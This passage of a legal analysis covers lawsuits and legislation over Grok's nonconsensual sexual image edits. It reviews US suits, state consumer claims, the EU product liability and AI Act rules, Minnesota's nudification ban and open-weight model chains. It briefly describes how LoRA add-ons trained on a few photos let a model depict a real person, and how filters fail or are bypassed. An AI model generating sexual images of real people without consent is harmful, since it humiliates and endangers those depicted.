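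### The private suits over Grok

As of early December 2026, no judge appears to have ruled on whether Grok was defective or xAI was negligent. The known rulings in these cases concern where the plaintiffs may sue, whether they must give their names, and whether to pause a case.

#### St. Clair

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that Grok altered real photos of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked, and that xAI failed to take the images down after she asked publicly and privately. The Verge reported that she claims public nuisance and argues that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed". Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, is known for bringing product liability claims against technology companies.

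The case quickly moved to federal court, and the two sides then disputed where it should be heard. xAI says the terms of service St. Clair accepted require her to sue in Texas. In July a federal judge in New York refused to pause the transfer to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). xAI's own suit accuses her of breaking the terms by suing in New York, and in August the company asked a Texas court to let that suit continue (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

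#### The California class action

Three other plaintiffs have joined Doe's class action. Two are X users who say Grok posted altered images of them in early January. One, a man from New Jersey, had uploaded a shirtless photo. The fourth plaintiff, known as South Carolina Roe, is not alleged to use X. According to court records described by KQED, she alleges that her father used Grok on pictures of her as a minor to make it appear that the two had just had sex. Police had arrested him by late February.

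xAI tried to make the plaintiffs reveal their names. Defendants have a legitimate interest in knowing who is accusing them, and American courts are normally open to the public. But publishing a woman's name in a case about a fake nude helps people find the picture. On 30 July the judge, P. Casey Pitts, let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms, because he found their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable, as reported in Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

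xAI also asked the court to move the case to Texas and to pause it while related criminal proceedings continued. It based the transfer request on X's terms, saying that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about updated terms and had kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that the New Jersey man had joined in 2009, when nothing in the terms bound him to later versions. Judge Pitts refused both requests on 28 September.

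xAI had lost a similar argument in August. In Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*, the plaintiff was a Grok user with a separate privacy complaint, and a federal judge in California held that Grok's screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. Such disputes arise only because these claimants have accounts. Someone like Roe, if she never joined X, hasn't agreed to sue anywhere in particular.

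#### The teenagers from Tennessee

The three Tennessee teenagers filed their class action in California in March. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say the perpetrator made the images with a phone app that used xAI's technology, then traded them for sexual material showing other children. The complaint alleges that xAI licenses Grok to such apps and runs their requests on its own servers. If that is true, xAI's computers made the images even though the company never dealt with the perpetrator directly.

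The teenagers rely partly on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain sexual offences sue if they were minors at the time, and on the federal law against trafficking. These statutes suit them better than ordinary negligence because Congress wrote them for sexual exploitation rather than physical accidents. The claims still depend on the teenagers' allegations that xAI knowingly designed Grok to produce sexual content, profited from it and left out protections that every other major AI company used.

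According to Lieff Cabraser, the lawyers amended the complaint to add two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes open-weight image models. One new plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of her at age 11. She also says that xAI's report to the national clearing house for missing and exploited children included only the original, innocent photo, and that the company didn't respond for weeks when investigators asked where the images had been made.

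In August, a self-described survivor of child sexual abuse filed another proposed class action. It also alleges that xAI reuses abusive pictures to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If she can prove this, xAI will find it much harder to describe the pictures as the work of users alone.

### Promises about safety

American states and cities can sue companies for misleading consumers. These claims concern the company's own false promises, so it matters little who wrote the prompt. They can also proceed when Section 230 blocks other claims. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024), an anonymous messaging app had promised to unmask and ban bullies but allegedly never did. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the product liability claims against the app's maker, but it let the claims over the broken promise proceed.

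Baltimore tried this approach first. Its *Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 March, seeks penalties and a court order under the city's consumer protection ordinance. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the city alleges that xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people.

Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November with what Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, describes as the first suits by states over the images. Both name SpaceX, X Corp. and the two xAI companies. They worked together but their cases differ, and Popular AI compares them:

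| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | Oregon Unlawful Trade Practices Act |
| Alleged wrongs | Misstating which safeguards existed and how well the companies enforced them; deliberately concealing risks | Misleading safety assurances; not disclosing known, significant defects; offering Grok without adequate safeguards at all |
| Orders sought | An injunction, restitution for consumers and the return of gains | A permanent injunction and the return of gains |
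| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per willful violation | $25,000 per willful violation |

Virginia's case depends on what the companies told people. Attorney General Jay Jones says millions of Virginians with X accounts believed "false reassurances that their data and images would be safe" (Office of the Attorney General of Virginia's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*). The companies can argue that a general policy against abuse does not guarantee that nobody will evade it.

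Oregon goes further by arguing that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was "unconscionable", regardless of what the companies promised. This resembles a design defect claim, but the state doesn't have to prove that Grok is a product or that anyone suffered physical injury. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) quotes Attorney General Dan Rayfield as calling the missing safeguards "a feature, not a bug".

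Some of Oregon's evidence is ambiguous. Reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Grok's new feature may have caused more abuse, but the companies may also have searched more thoroughly after the scandal broke. The state also claims that fewer than 13,500 of more than 135,000 xAI reports initially gave investigators enough information to act on. This claim is more damaging because xAI controls what it puts in its reports.

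The penalties depend mostly on how the courts count violations. If a Virginia court counted each misleading public statement once, the total might be less than the companies spend on lawyers. If it counted a separate violation for each of a million account holders, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Oregon wants its court to count every misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic separately, but that doesn't settle whether one statement to a million people is one misrepresentation or a million.

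The companies' spokesperson says they promptly tightened the protections and that classifiers now screen every prompt and output. That could help the companies resist an injunction, but it does less to answer the claim that they misled people earlier. Virginia also says its investigators were still getting inconsistent results shortly before it sued.

Even if the states win, the people in the pictures may receive nothing. Penalties go to the state, and restitution usually goes to consumers who paid for something. A woman who has never used X bought nothing from the companies and didn't rely on any promise from them.

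### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including AI systems, whether people download them or use them online. Information is still not a product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the older rules, an Austrian newspaper had wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and the CJEU held that the article didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Likewise, the generator that made a fake nude may be a defective product even though the image itself is not.

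The directive can't help the people whom Grok digitally undressed in January 2026. It could apply to later versions of Grok, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Anyone who suffers harm can claim, including a person who never used the tool, and the company can't exclude its liability by contract.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the preamble includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by a child or by a machine operator who loses concentration. A court could decide that this covers a user who sets out to humiliate someone, because his conduct is foreseeable, or that it doesn't, because his misuse is unreasonable. A specific legal duty to block the digital undressing of people would help the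 claimant, because she could then argue that the product isn't as safe as the law requires.

Under Article 13, a company's liability for a defective product isn't reduced because a third party, such as a user who deliberately does wrong, also helped to cause the damage. This rule establishes much of what Doe has to argue from *Weirum*, but the claimant must still prove that the defect contributed to her injury.

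She also gets help with the evidence. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, such as test results. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

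#### Which harms count

The directive allows compensation only for death, personal injury, property damage and loss of data. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which means a condition that affects the person's general health and might require treatment. In the preamble, the legislators state that an infringement of privacy doesn't by itself create liability.

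Two people with similar pictures could therefore get different results. One of the Tennessee teenagers reportedly can't sleep without medical help. In Europe, a girl in her position who was diagnosed with post-traumatic stress or an anxiety disorder could claim for the condition and the cost of treatment, and also for the resulting suffering if her country's law allows that. Doe describes shock, embarrassment and panic. A woman who had the same reactions but no diagnosis would have no claim under the directive, however humiliating the picture was and however many people saw it.

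Legislators drew the line here because strict liability makes a company pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, and they were reluctant to extend that to every hurt feeling or disclosed secret. But the rule suits image abuse poorly, because the main injury is losing control over images of one's own body, and illness is only one possible consequence. The rule also gives victims a reason to seek a diagnosis they might not otherwise need.

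The directive doesn't bind the UK. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 refers to "goods" and doesn't mention software, so a claimant there would probably first have to establish that software counts as a product, which the directive has now settled in the EU.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of the gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It wasn't limited to physical or psychological injury, so it could have helped with privacy claims wherever national law allowed them. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. In Europe, a person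 whose privacy was violated but whose health was not harmed must therefore rely on the GDPR or her own country's law, without the rules in the new directive that make a case easier to prove.

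## Laws on tools built for abuse and tools open to abuse

Jane Doe and the Tennessee teenagers have to fit their claims against xAI into rules that judges developed for products such as cars and circular saws. In the past few years, legislators have also written rules specifically for AI tools that make fakes of real people. Some of these laws apply only to tools built for abuse, such as an app that only undresses people in photographs. Others also cover a general-purpose tool like Grok if its provider has left it open to abuse. An undressing app's purpose is usually easy to show, but Grok has other uses, so legislators who want to cover its foreseeable misuse have to decide how much a provider must do to prevent it.

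### Statutes aimed at dedicated tools

Services built to digitally undress people in photos had millions of users well before Grok could edit photos on X. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) repeats figures from RAINN, an American organisation that fights sexual violence. More than 24 million people used such services in one month, and sixteen websites received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. In one study, fewer than half of the apps asked whether the person in the photo had consented.

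California responded with AB 621, in force since January 2026. It strengthened an existing statute that lets people sue over sexually explicit fakes of themselves. They can now also sue anyone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids or abets, the making or sharing of such fakes. The law defines a "deepfake pornography service" as one whose primary purpose is to make this material. If a company that helps keep such a service running, for instance by hosting it, receives evidence of what the service does and still supplies it 30 days later, a court will presume that the company is breaking the law too. Damages can reach $250,000 where the defendant acted with malice.

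Musicians lobbied for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, after songs with cloned vocals began to circulate. The act makes a person liable for distributing software or any other tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation, and it treats a simulated voice as a voice. A website that offers ready-made clones of famous singers without their permission fits that description. A general voice-cloning tool that authors use to record audiobooks in their own voices probably doesn't, even if some customers use it to imitate their relatives.

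The British government announced in December 2025 that it would ban nudification tools, and in January 2026 it chose to do so through the Crime and Policing Bill. It planned to criminalise supplying tools designed to make intimate images of people without their consent. The bill already contained a comparable offence of making, possessing or supplying a program "made or adapted" to create child sexual abuse material. By contrast, the offence on which Jess Asato relies punishes the person who creates a particular picture.

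All of these tests depend on a tool's purpose, which is easy to establish when the operator advertises it. RAINN quotes one app's slogan, "Undress Any Girl You Want", which makes its purpose clear without expert evidence. An operator can rename its product a photo editor or a virtual fitting room, but a judge can still consider how the operator trained and promoted the tool, and what customers do with it. Purpose becomes harder to establish as the tool acquires legitimate uses, and Grok, which answers questions and writes code, is well outside any "primary purpose" test. California's wording on facilitation isn't limited to dedicated services, so a claimant could try to use it against xAI, but she would have to prove that the company knew of the abuse or was reckless about it.

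### Cases against undressing sites

In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of sixteen popular undressing sites under California's existing Unfair Competition Law, which lets public lawyers act against businesses that break other laws. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. One operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and to stay out of the business. That is a good result for a city government, but the payment is small for a market with 200 million visits in six months, and a site that blocks Californians can still make fake nude images of them for users elsewhere.

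ClothOff, one of the best-known undressing apps, shows why the remaining operators are hard to reach. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind it, which is registered in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italian users' data. That month a teenager in New Jersey sued the company in federal court. She alleges that a classmate used ClothOff on a photo taken when she was 14, and she wants the app shut down and the pictures deleted. One of her lawyers has said they believe a brother and sister in Belarus run it.

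The plaintiff suing ClothOff should have little trouble showing what the tool is for. Serving court papers on its operators and making them obey a judgment will be harder. More severe penalties for dedicated tools wouldn't help much with that, which is why AB 621 also applies to companies that supply the operators and can be located. Large providers such as xAI are easy to find and can pay, but the law deliberately doesn't cover them.

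### The EU's ban

The EU wrote one ban to cover both tools built for abuse and tools open to abuse. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in Article 5, which lists the practices the Act forbids outright. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The prohibitions have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

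Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. The ban does not cover material to which the person has given explicit, informed and specific consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. It applies regardless of consent and even if the child is not identifiable. National law can still allow the police to handle such material, or testers to check whether a system produces it.

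#### Bikinis and obvious fakes

Legislators explain in recital 12 that the ban covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, among other intimate parts, but not "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed". The bikini pictures of Doe and Asato would therefore be lawful under Article 5 if Grok made them today, unless the bikini were skimpy or transparent enough to expose one of those parts. Both women would still have to rely on data protection law, privacy torts or product liability.

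For pictures that do show intimate parts, however, xAI's argument that nobody would believe them fails under the recital. Material is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body credibly, even if the scene is implausible or the body doesn't match the person's real one. A convincing nude of an MP on the moon would count. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies are excluded, so most satire remains lawful.

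Altering an already intimate picture doesn't count either, unless the change exposes more or alters the sexual activity shown. Article 5 doesn't forbid a model from brightening an existing nude or changing the background at a user's request, although sharing the result may well be a crime.

The ban includes audio, so a tool that makes a real person sound as if they are taking part in a sexual act can fall under it. The ban does not cover voice clones used to defraud pensioners.

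#### Intended purpose

A provider can break the ban in the new paragraph 1a in two ways. One is to provide a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. A provider that advertises an app for undressing strangers therefore can't avoid the ban by forbidding that use in its terms.

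The legislators didn't want to ban every tool for making nude images. An adult performer may want AI pictures of herself, and a surgeon may want to show a patient the likely result of an operation. Under recital 12, a provider that offers a tool for such purposes should distribute it in a way that reliably collects the depicted person's consent and provides proof of it. A box that the user ticks on that person's behalf would hardly be enough, since the user is the person most likely to lie about consent.

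#### Foreseeable misuse

The other way of breaking the ban matters more for Grok. A general-purpose system is forbidden if all of the following are true:

1. Its design, training, capabilities or functions make the forbidden material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. Users can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome and correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

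The word "reproducible" protects a provider whose model produces a result that nobody can get again. The condition on modification protects a provider when someone has modified the system to do what the provider had prevented. Neither would have helped xAI with the plain requests in Reuters' test. But the reporters didn't ask for nudity, so a regulator would need separate tests for the pictures that Article 5 covers.

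xAI would also struggle to claim that it couldn't foresee the misuse. SpaceX warned investors in its stock market filing, which the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes, that third parties "have in the past used, and may in the future use" its AI for improper purposes, including privacy violations. Such warnings are routine and lawyers tend to write them broadly. But a company that has told its investors about a risk can't easily tell a regulator that nobody saw it coming.

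In most cases, the provider's compliance will depend on its safeguards. Under Recital 12, companies may still develop a model capable of making such images, including nudes of real people, as long as they prevent the system they put on the market from producing them.

#### Deployers and private users

The rule for deployers is much more lenient. An organisation that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it does so to make the forbidden material. A clothes shop doesn't break the ban by editing its catalogue with a poorly protected image generator, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude. The supplier has to provide the safeguards, and the shop may know nothing about them.

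This leaves a gap for a network that builds a badly protected chatbot into its service. X, which deploys Grok, can say that its purpose is to entertain people and keep them on the site. To hold X responsible under Article 5, a regulator would have to show that X either wanted the forbidden images or acts as a provider itself. The gap matters less with Grok because the regulator can proceed against xAI, but it would matter more if a network used a model from a small company abroad.

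The AI Act usually doesn't cover someone who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. That person may still face prosecution under national criminal law, which recital 15 leaves intact.

#### Supervision and fines

The Commission can supervise Grok under the AI Act because Grok is embedded in X, a very large platform. It would start from the risk assessments that X must make under the Digital Services Act, but X never mentioned Grok in them. National authorities supervise most dedicated undressing apps, whose operators rarely train a large model themselves.

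The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A group with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so the operator of an undressing app with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of no more than €140,000. This lower limit protects start-ups from ruin, which makes sense for a firm whose filter wasn't quite good enough but little sense for one whose whole business is the abuse, although an authority can also have such a firm's product taken off the market.

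None of the money goes to the people in the pictures, and the ban gives them no claim of their own. The regulation does not change national remedies for violations of privacy, image rights and dignity. But the ban may help indirectly in a claim over a defective product, since breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that the product was defective.

### What counts as reasonable and adequate

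The measures Recital 12 says a provider might take include training the model to refuse, restricting who may use certain functions, watching for patterns of abuse, responding to complaints, and the filters and cleaner training data that Doe proposes in her lawsuit. A provider need not take all of them, because the measures only have to be reasonable for the particular system. A company that runs its model on its own servers can check every output, so it is reasonable to expect the company to do so.

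Under the same recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. The first condition compares a provider with its competitors, which puts xAI in a difficult position after Reuters' test. Because of the second, providers cannot defend poor filters by showing that the rest of the industry's are equally poor.

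People disagree about whether a provider should be liable when a user gets round its filter. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated systems, thinks providers with safeguards shouldn't be liable for users who circumvent them. There is a good case for this. No filter stops everyone, and a company has less reason to invest in a better filter if it is liable for every failure than if the investment can earn it protection. A user who deliberately defeats a safeguard is also plainly more to blame than the company that installed it.

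The opposing view is that a provider must show that its safeguards work reliably before it can use them as a defense. Otherwise, even a filter that blocks a few obvious words would excuse the provider, and every user who obtained abusive output would count as having circumvented the filter. xAI has described the abuse of Grok in roughly this way.

The regulation is closer to the second view, with some protection for careful providers. Safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways of bypassing them without significant technical modification. If someone reports a new bypass, the provider must make reasonable corrections. A provider that tested its system well and quickly fixed a weakness no one had thought of should be safe, unlike one that left a known weakness open for months.

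Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden material, whereas the recital allows measures that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A court will give priority to the article, but "reliably" can't sensibly mean "always", because then no general image generator could comply. How many failures are acceptable still has to be decided.

#### A million abusive requests

At the scale of these services, filters that miss even a small percentage of requests can let through many images. If users send a million requests for nude images of real people without their consent, the service delivers 30,000 images if its filters miss 3 percent of the requests and 130,000 if they miss 13 percent. A million such requests is plausible, given that Grok's account on X posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, though most of those probably showed no intimate parts.

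Several filters can work far better than one. Suppose a prompt filter misses 13 percent of abusive requests and a separate check on finished images misses 3 percent of abusive ones. If the two failed independently, only 0.39 percent of abusive requests would succeed. They would probably fail together more often than that, because a request that gets past the first filter may well produce an image that gets past the second. Even at 0.39 percent, a million abusive requests could produce images of up to 3,900 people.

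A failure rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were tested. A tester who uses only blunt requests will find fewer failures than one who tries indirect wording, and neither rate measures how often the tool fails on real users' prompts. A high rate on deliberately difficult prompts may be less worrying than a low rate on the most common ones. The number of abusive images also depends on how many people try to make them, which a provider can reduce by suspending repeat offenders or by not advertising a "spicy" mode.

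For these reasons, a single permitted failure rate would be a poor standard. A regulator would do better to ask for several kinds of evidence: how the system responds to ordinary abusive requests, how it compares with competing systems on the same prompts, how many forbidden images the provider finds in its own logs, and how quickly the provider fixes reported problems. The regulator should also ask how many lawful requests the filters refuse. A provider could reach a failure rate of zero by refusing to edit any photo of a person, but then swimwear retailers, doctors and people editing holiday photos could not use the tool for lawful edits of such photos.

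### Minnesota's stricter law

Minnesota's legislators allowed no such trade-off when they banned nudification technology. One man had made sexual deepfakes of more than 80 women he knew, and three of them testified at the first hearing in February 2026. Jessica Guistolise said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt while she recovered and helped find the other women. The bill passed by 197 votes to one, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the law as part of a shift from punishing individuals to restricting the tools they use.

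The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or video with it, or from doing so on a user's behalf. It also bans advertising such a service. To nudify means to show an intimate part that the original didn't show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the identifiable person depicted.

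There is one exemption, for tools that require the user's own technical or artistic skill. It protects the maker of an editing program in which a user paints a body by hand, because that takes considerable skill, but it does not cover Grok, where typing four words takes none.

| | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Minnesota, chapter 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers, and deployers who use a tool in order to make the forbidden material | Owners and controllers of any service, and anyone who advertises it |
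| Type of material | Realistic images, video and audio | Realistic images and video |
| Consent of the adult shown | Makes the material lawful | No exception |
| Good safeguards | Protect the provider of a general-purpose tool | No defence in the text |
| Highest penalty | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, with a lower limit for small companies | $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use |
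| Claim for the affected person | None under the AI Act itself | Up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal costs |
| Status in early December 2026 | Applicable since 2 December | On hold since 2 October while xAI appeals |

The private claim is unusually favorable to plaintiffs. The affected person can recover damages for mental anguish without a diagnosis, which the EU's product liability rules would require. A court can triple the damages. She can sue if either she or the company is based in Minnesota, regardless of where the user was.

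Each use counts separately, so the penalties could grow quickly. A thousand forbidden images could in theory cost a company $500 million, though a court can impose less. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026) notes that the money goes into a dedicated account. The state spends it on services for crime victims.

The act defines intimate parts more broadly than the EU does. It uses the definition in Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh and any human breast. Under a literal reading, a tool breaks the law if it turns a photo of a man in a suit into one of him in swimming trunks, even at his own request. But the test of what a reasonable person "would believe" gives companies an argument that the EU has ruled out. If @grok posts a fake nude of a woman directly under a user's request for it, xAI can argue that no reasonable person would believe the body was hers.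 A court would probably prefer to consider how the picture itself looks, because the law would otherwise not cover many of the images it was written for.

A company might also argue that it doesn't "allow" a use that it forbids and tries to block. If courts accepted this argument, safeguards would matter again under the law, perhaps depending on how serious the company's efforts were. But the separate ban on nudifying an image on a user's behalf doesn't use the word "allow", and it describes what Grok does fairly closely.

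### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's Attorney General, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It doesn't deny that the state may act against fake nudes. Its argument is that the law restricts speech because of its content, which American courts allow only if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It also argues that the law is overbroad, meaning that it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech the state may punish. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) quotes the company as calling it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech".

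Minnesota mainly replies that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says with it. The state compares Grok's editing function to lock picks for breaking into a bookshop, which have nothing to do with the ideas in the books. It also argues that xAI can't argue on its users' behalf. The company says it forbids users to undress real people in images and has sued some who did, so its interests differ from theirs.

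The state's second point is a good one, but its claim that the law has nothing to do with content is difficult to accept, because one can't tell whether an image breaks the law without looking at what it shows. A law that depends on content can still be upheld. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's Supreme Court applied the strictest test to a law against sharing intimate pictures without consent and upheld it. But that law applied only when the pictures were shared without consent and the person sharing them knew or had reason to know this, and it contained several exceptions. The nudification law has no exception for consent and doesn't require knowledge.

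Overbreadth is therefore xAI's best argument. A woman considering breast reconstruction after cancer is a more serious example than the man who wants to see himself in swimming trunks. The state can answer that such cases are few compared with the abuse, and that a challenge to a whole law succeeds only if its unlawful applications are substantial relative to its lawful ones. The legislature could have removed most of the problem by copying the EU's exception for consent.

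The ACLU of Minnesota supported the bill in February, before it was amended (*HF 1606*, 2026). Jeff Kosseff, who has written about Section 230, told MPR News that Minnesota probably has a stronger case than California had when a court blocked much of its law on election deepfakes, because political speech receives more protection. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to the law, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

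#### From refusal to pause

On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law immediately, and on 4 September he refused to suspend it for the length of the lawsuit. He held that xAI had waited too long by suing almost three months after the governor signed the bill, reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply" in the state's favour. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* reports that he called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later.

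xAI had told the court that it would suspend functions for users in Minnesota, and Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that the company had changed Grok there before the September ruling. xAI can therefore offer a more restricted version in one state, which weakens its claim of irreparable harm. But if the functions it switched off were lawful, the change also supports its complaint that the law deprives users of lawful functions.

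On 9 September, Miller (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* that Judge Frank had also declined to pause the law during the appeal. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, paused it on 2 October in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. Appeals courts normally consider an applicant's chances of winning before they grant such a request, but the order is only a mildly encouraging sign for xAI. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company told the court Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against such images.

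xAI sued only the Attorney General, so it isn't clear that the pause prevents affected people from bringing their own claims. One who tried would meet the other defences anyway. The act leaves Section 230 as it is, and a company could still argue that the user alone created the picture.

#### Liability without fault

Even if xAI's protections are rigorous, the company has reason to object strongly to the law, because under Minnesota's rules even a very good filter doesn't prevent liability. In the example above, a provider that stopped 99.6 percent of the abuse could still face penalties of up to $1.95 billion for the 3,900 failures.

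*Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) says the law imposes strict liability and predicts that the appeal will clarify what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. The classic precedent is *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers who risked prison for books they hadn't read would sell only those they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too.

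xAI can say the same about image editing. A provider that must pay up to $500,000 for each mistake will probably refuse many harmless requests. There are two differences, though. A bookseller can't read everything on the shelves, whereas xAI says that its classifiers already screen every prompt and output. And the bookseller only sold what others had written, while Grok makes the picture. The comparison is much closer for a company that merely carries someone else's tool.

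The EU's approach would be easier to defend in an American court, since a provider with good safeguards can be confident it is acting lawfully, and people can still have pictures of themselves made if they consent. But the woman in one of the 3,900 pictures gets nothing from a provider that complied with the law. Minnesota would make the company pay her regardless of fault, as a manufacturer pays for a defective product even if it took care in making it. A legislature could combine the two approaches by reserving the large penalties for providers with poor safeguards and compensating the affected person for her actual losses in every case. Even that would need to survive *Smith*, but liability for actual losses is much less likely to deter a provider from lawful business than a penalty of $500,000 per picture.

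## Open-weight models, model hubs and app stores

xAI can screen every prompt because Grok runs on computers it controls. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, since anyone can download the model's parameters, or weights, and run it at home. The developer then sees no prompts and can't refuse a request, suspend a user or recall the copies. If it supplied a filter with the model, the user can delete it.

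People who download a model can also change it. A popular method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers on new pictures. The user loads these numbers as an add-on file together with the base model. If the new pictures all show one woman, the model can then generate images of her. Many people have posted enough photos of themselves for this. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites online guides that say it takes as few as 20 photos, 15 minutes and a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

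### From base model to finished picture

Suppose a man uses an app to make nude pictures of a former colleague. Several other people and companies may have contributed, and most of them could have done something to prevent it.

| Step | What happens | What could have prevented the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A developer releases the weights of a general image model | Removing nude pictures from the training data, or not releasing the weights |
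| Add-on | A hobbyist trains a LoRA on photos from the woman's Instagram account | Asking her first |
| Model hub | A website for sharing models publishes the file | Demanding proof of consent for models of real people, or removing the file |
| App | A small firm builds an app that runs the model and the add-on | Filtering prompts and checking finished pictures |
| App store | Apple or Google offers the app | Testing the app before approving it |
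| Payment | A payment firm handles the subscription | Refusing to serve the app |
| User | The man types the prompt | Leaving her alone |

The company that runs the app is the only one in this chain that can see the prompt. If the man downloads both files and runs them himself, he uses no app, store or subscription, and nobody can check what he asks for.

A developer can make its model worse at generating nudity, but this does more to stop casual users than determined ones, because other people can restore the ability by fine-tuning. Some add-ons are written for such altered models. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes add-ons that depict American politicians and work with BigLust, a model people mainly use to generate pornography.

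### Models of real people on the hubs

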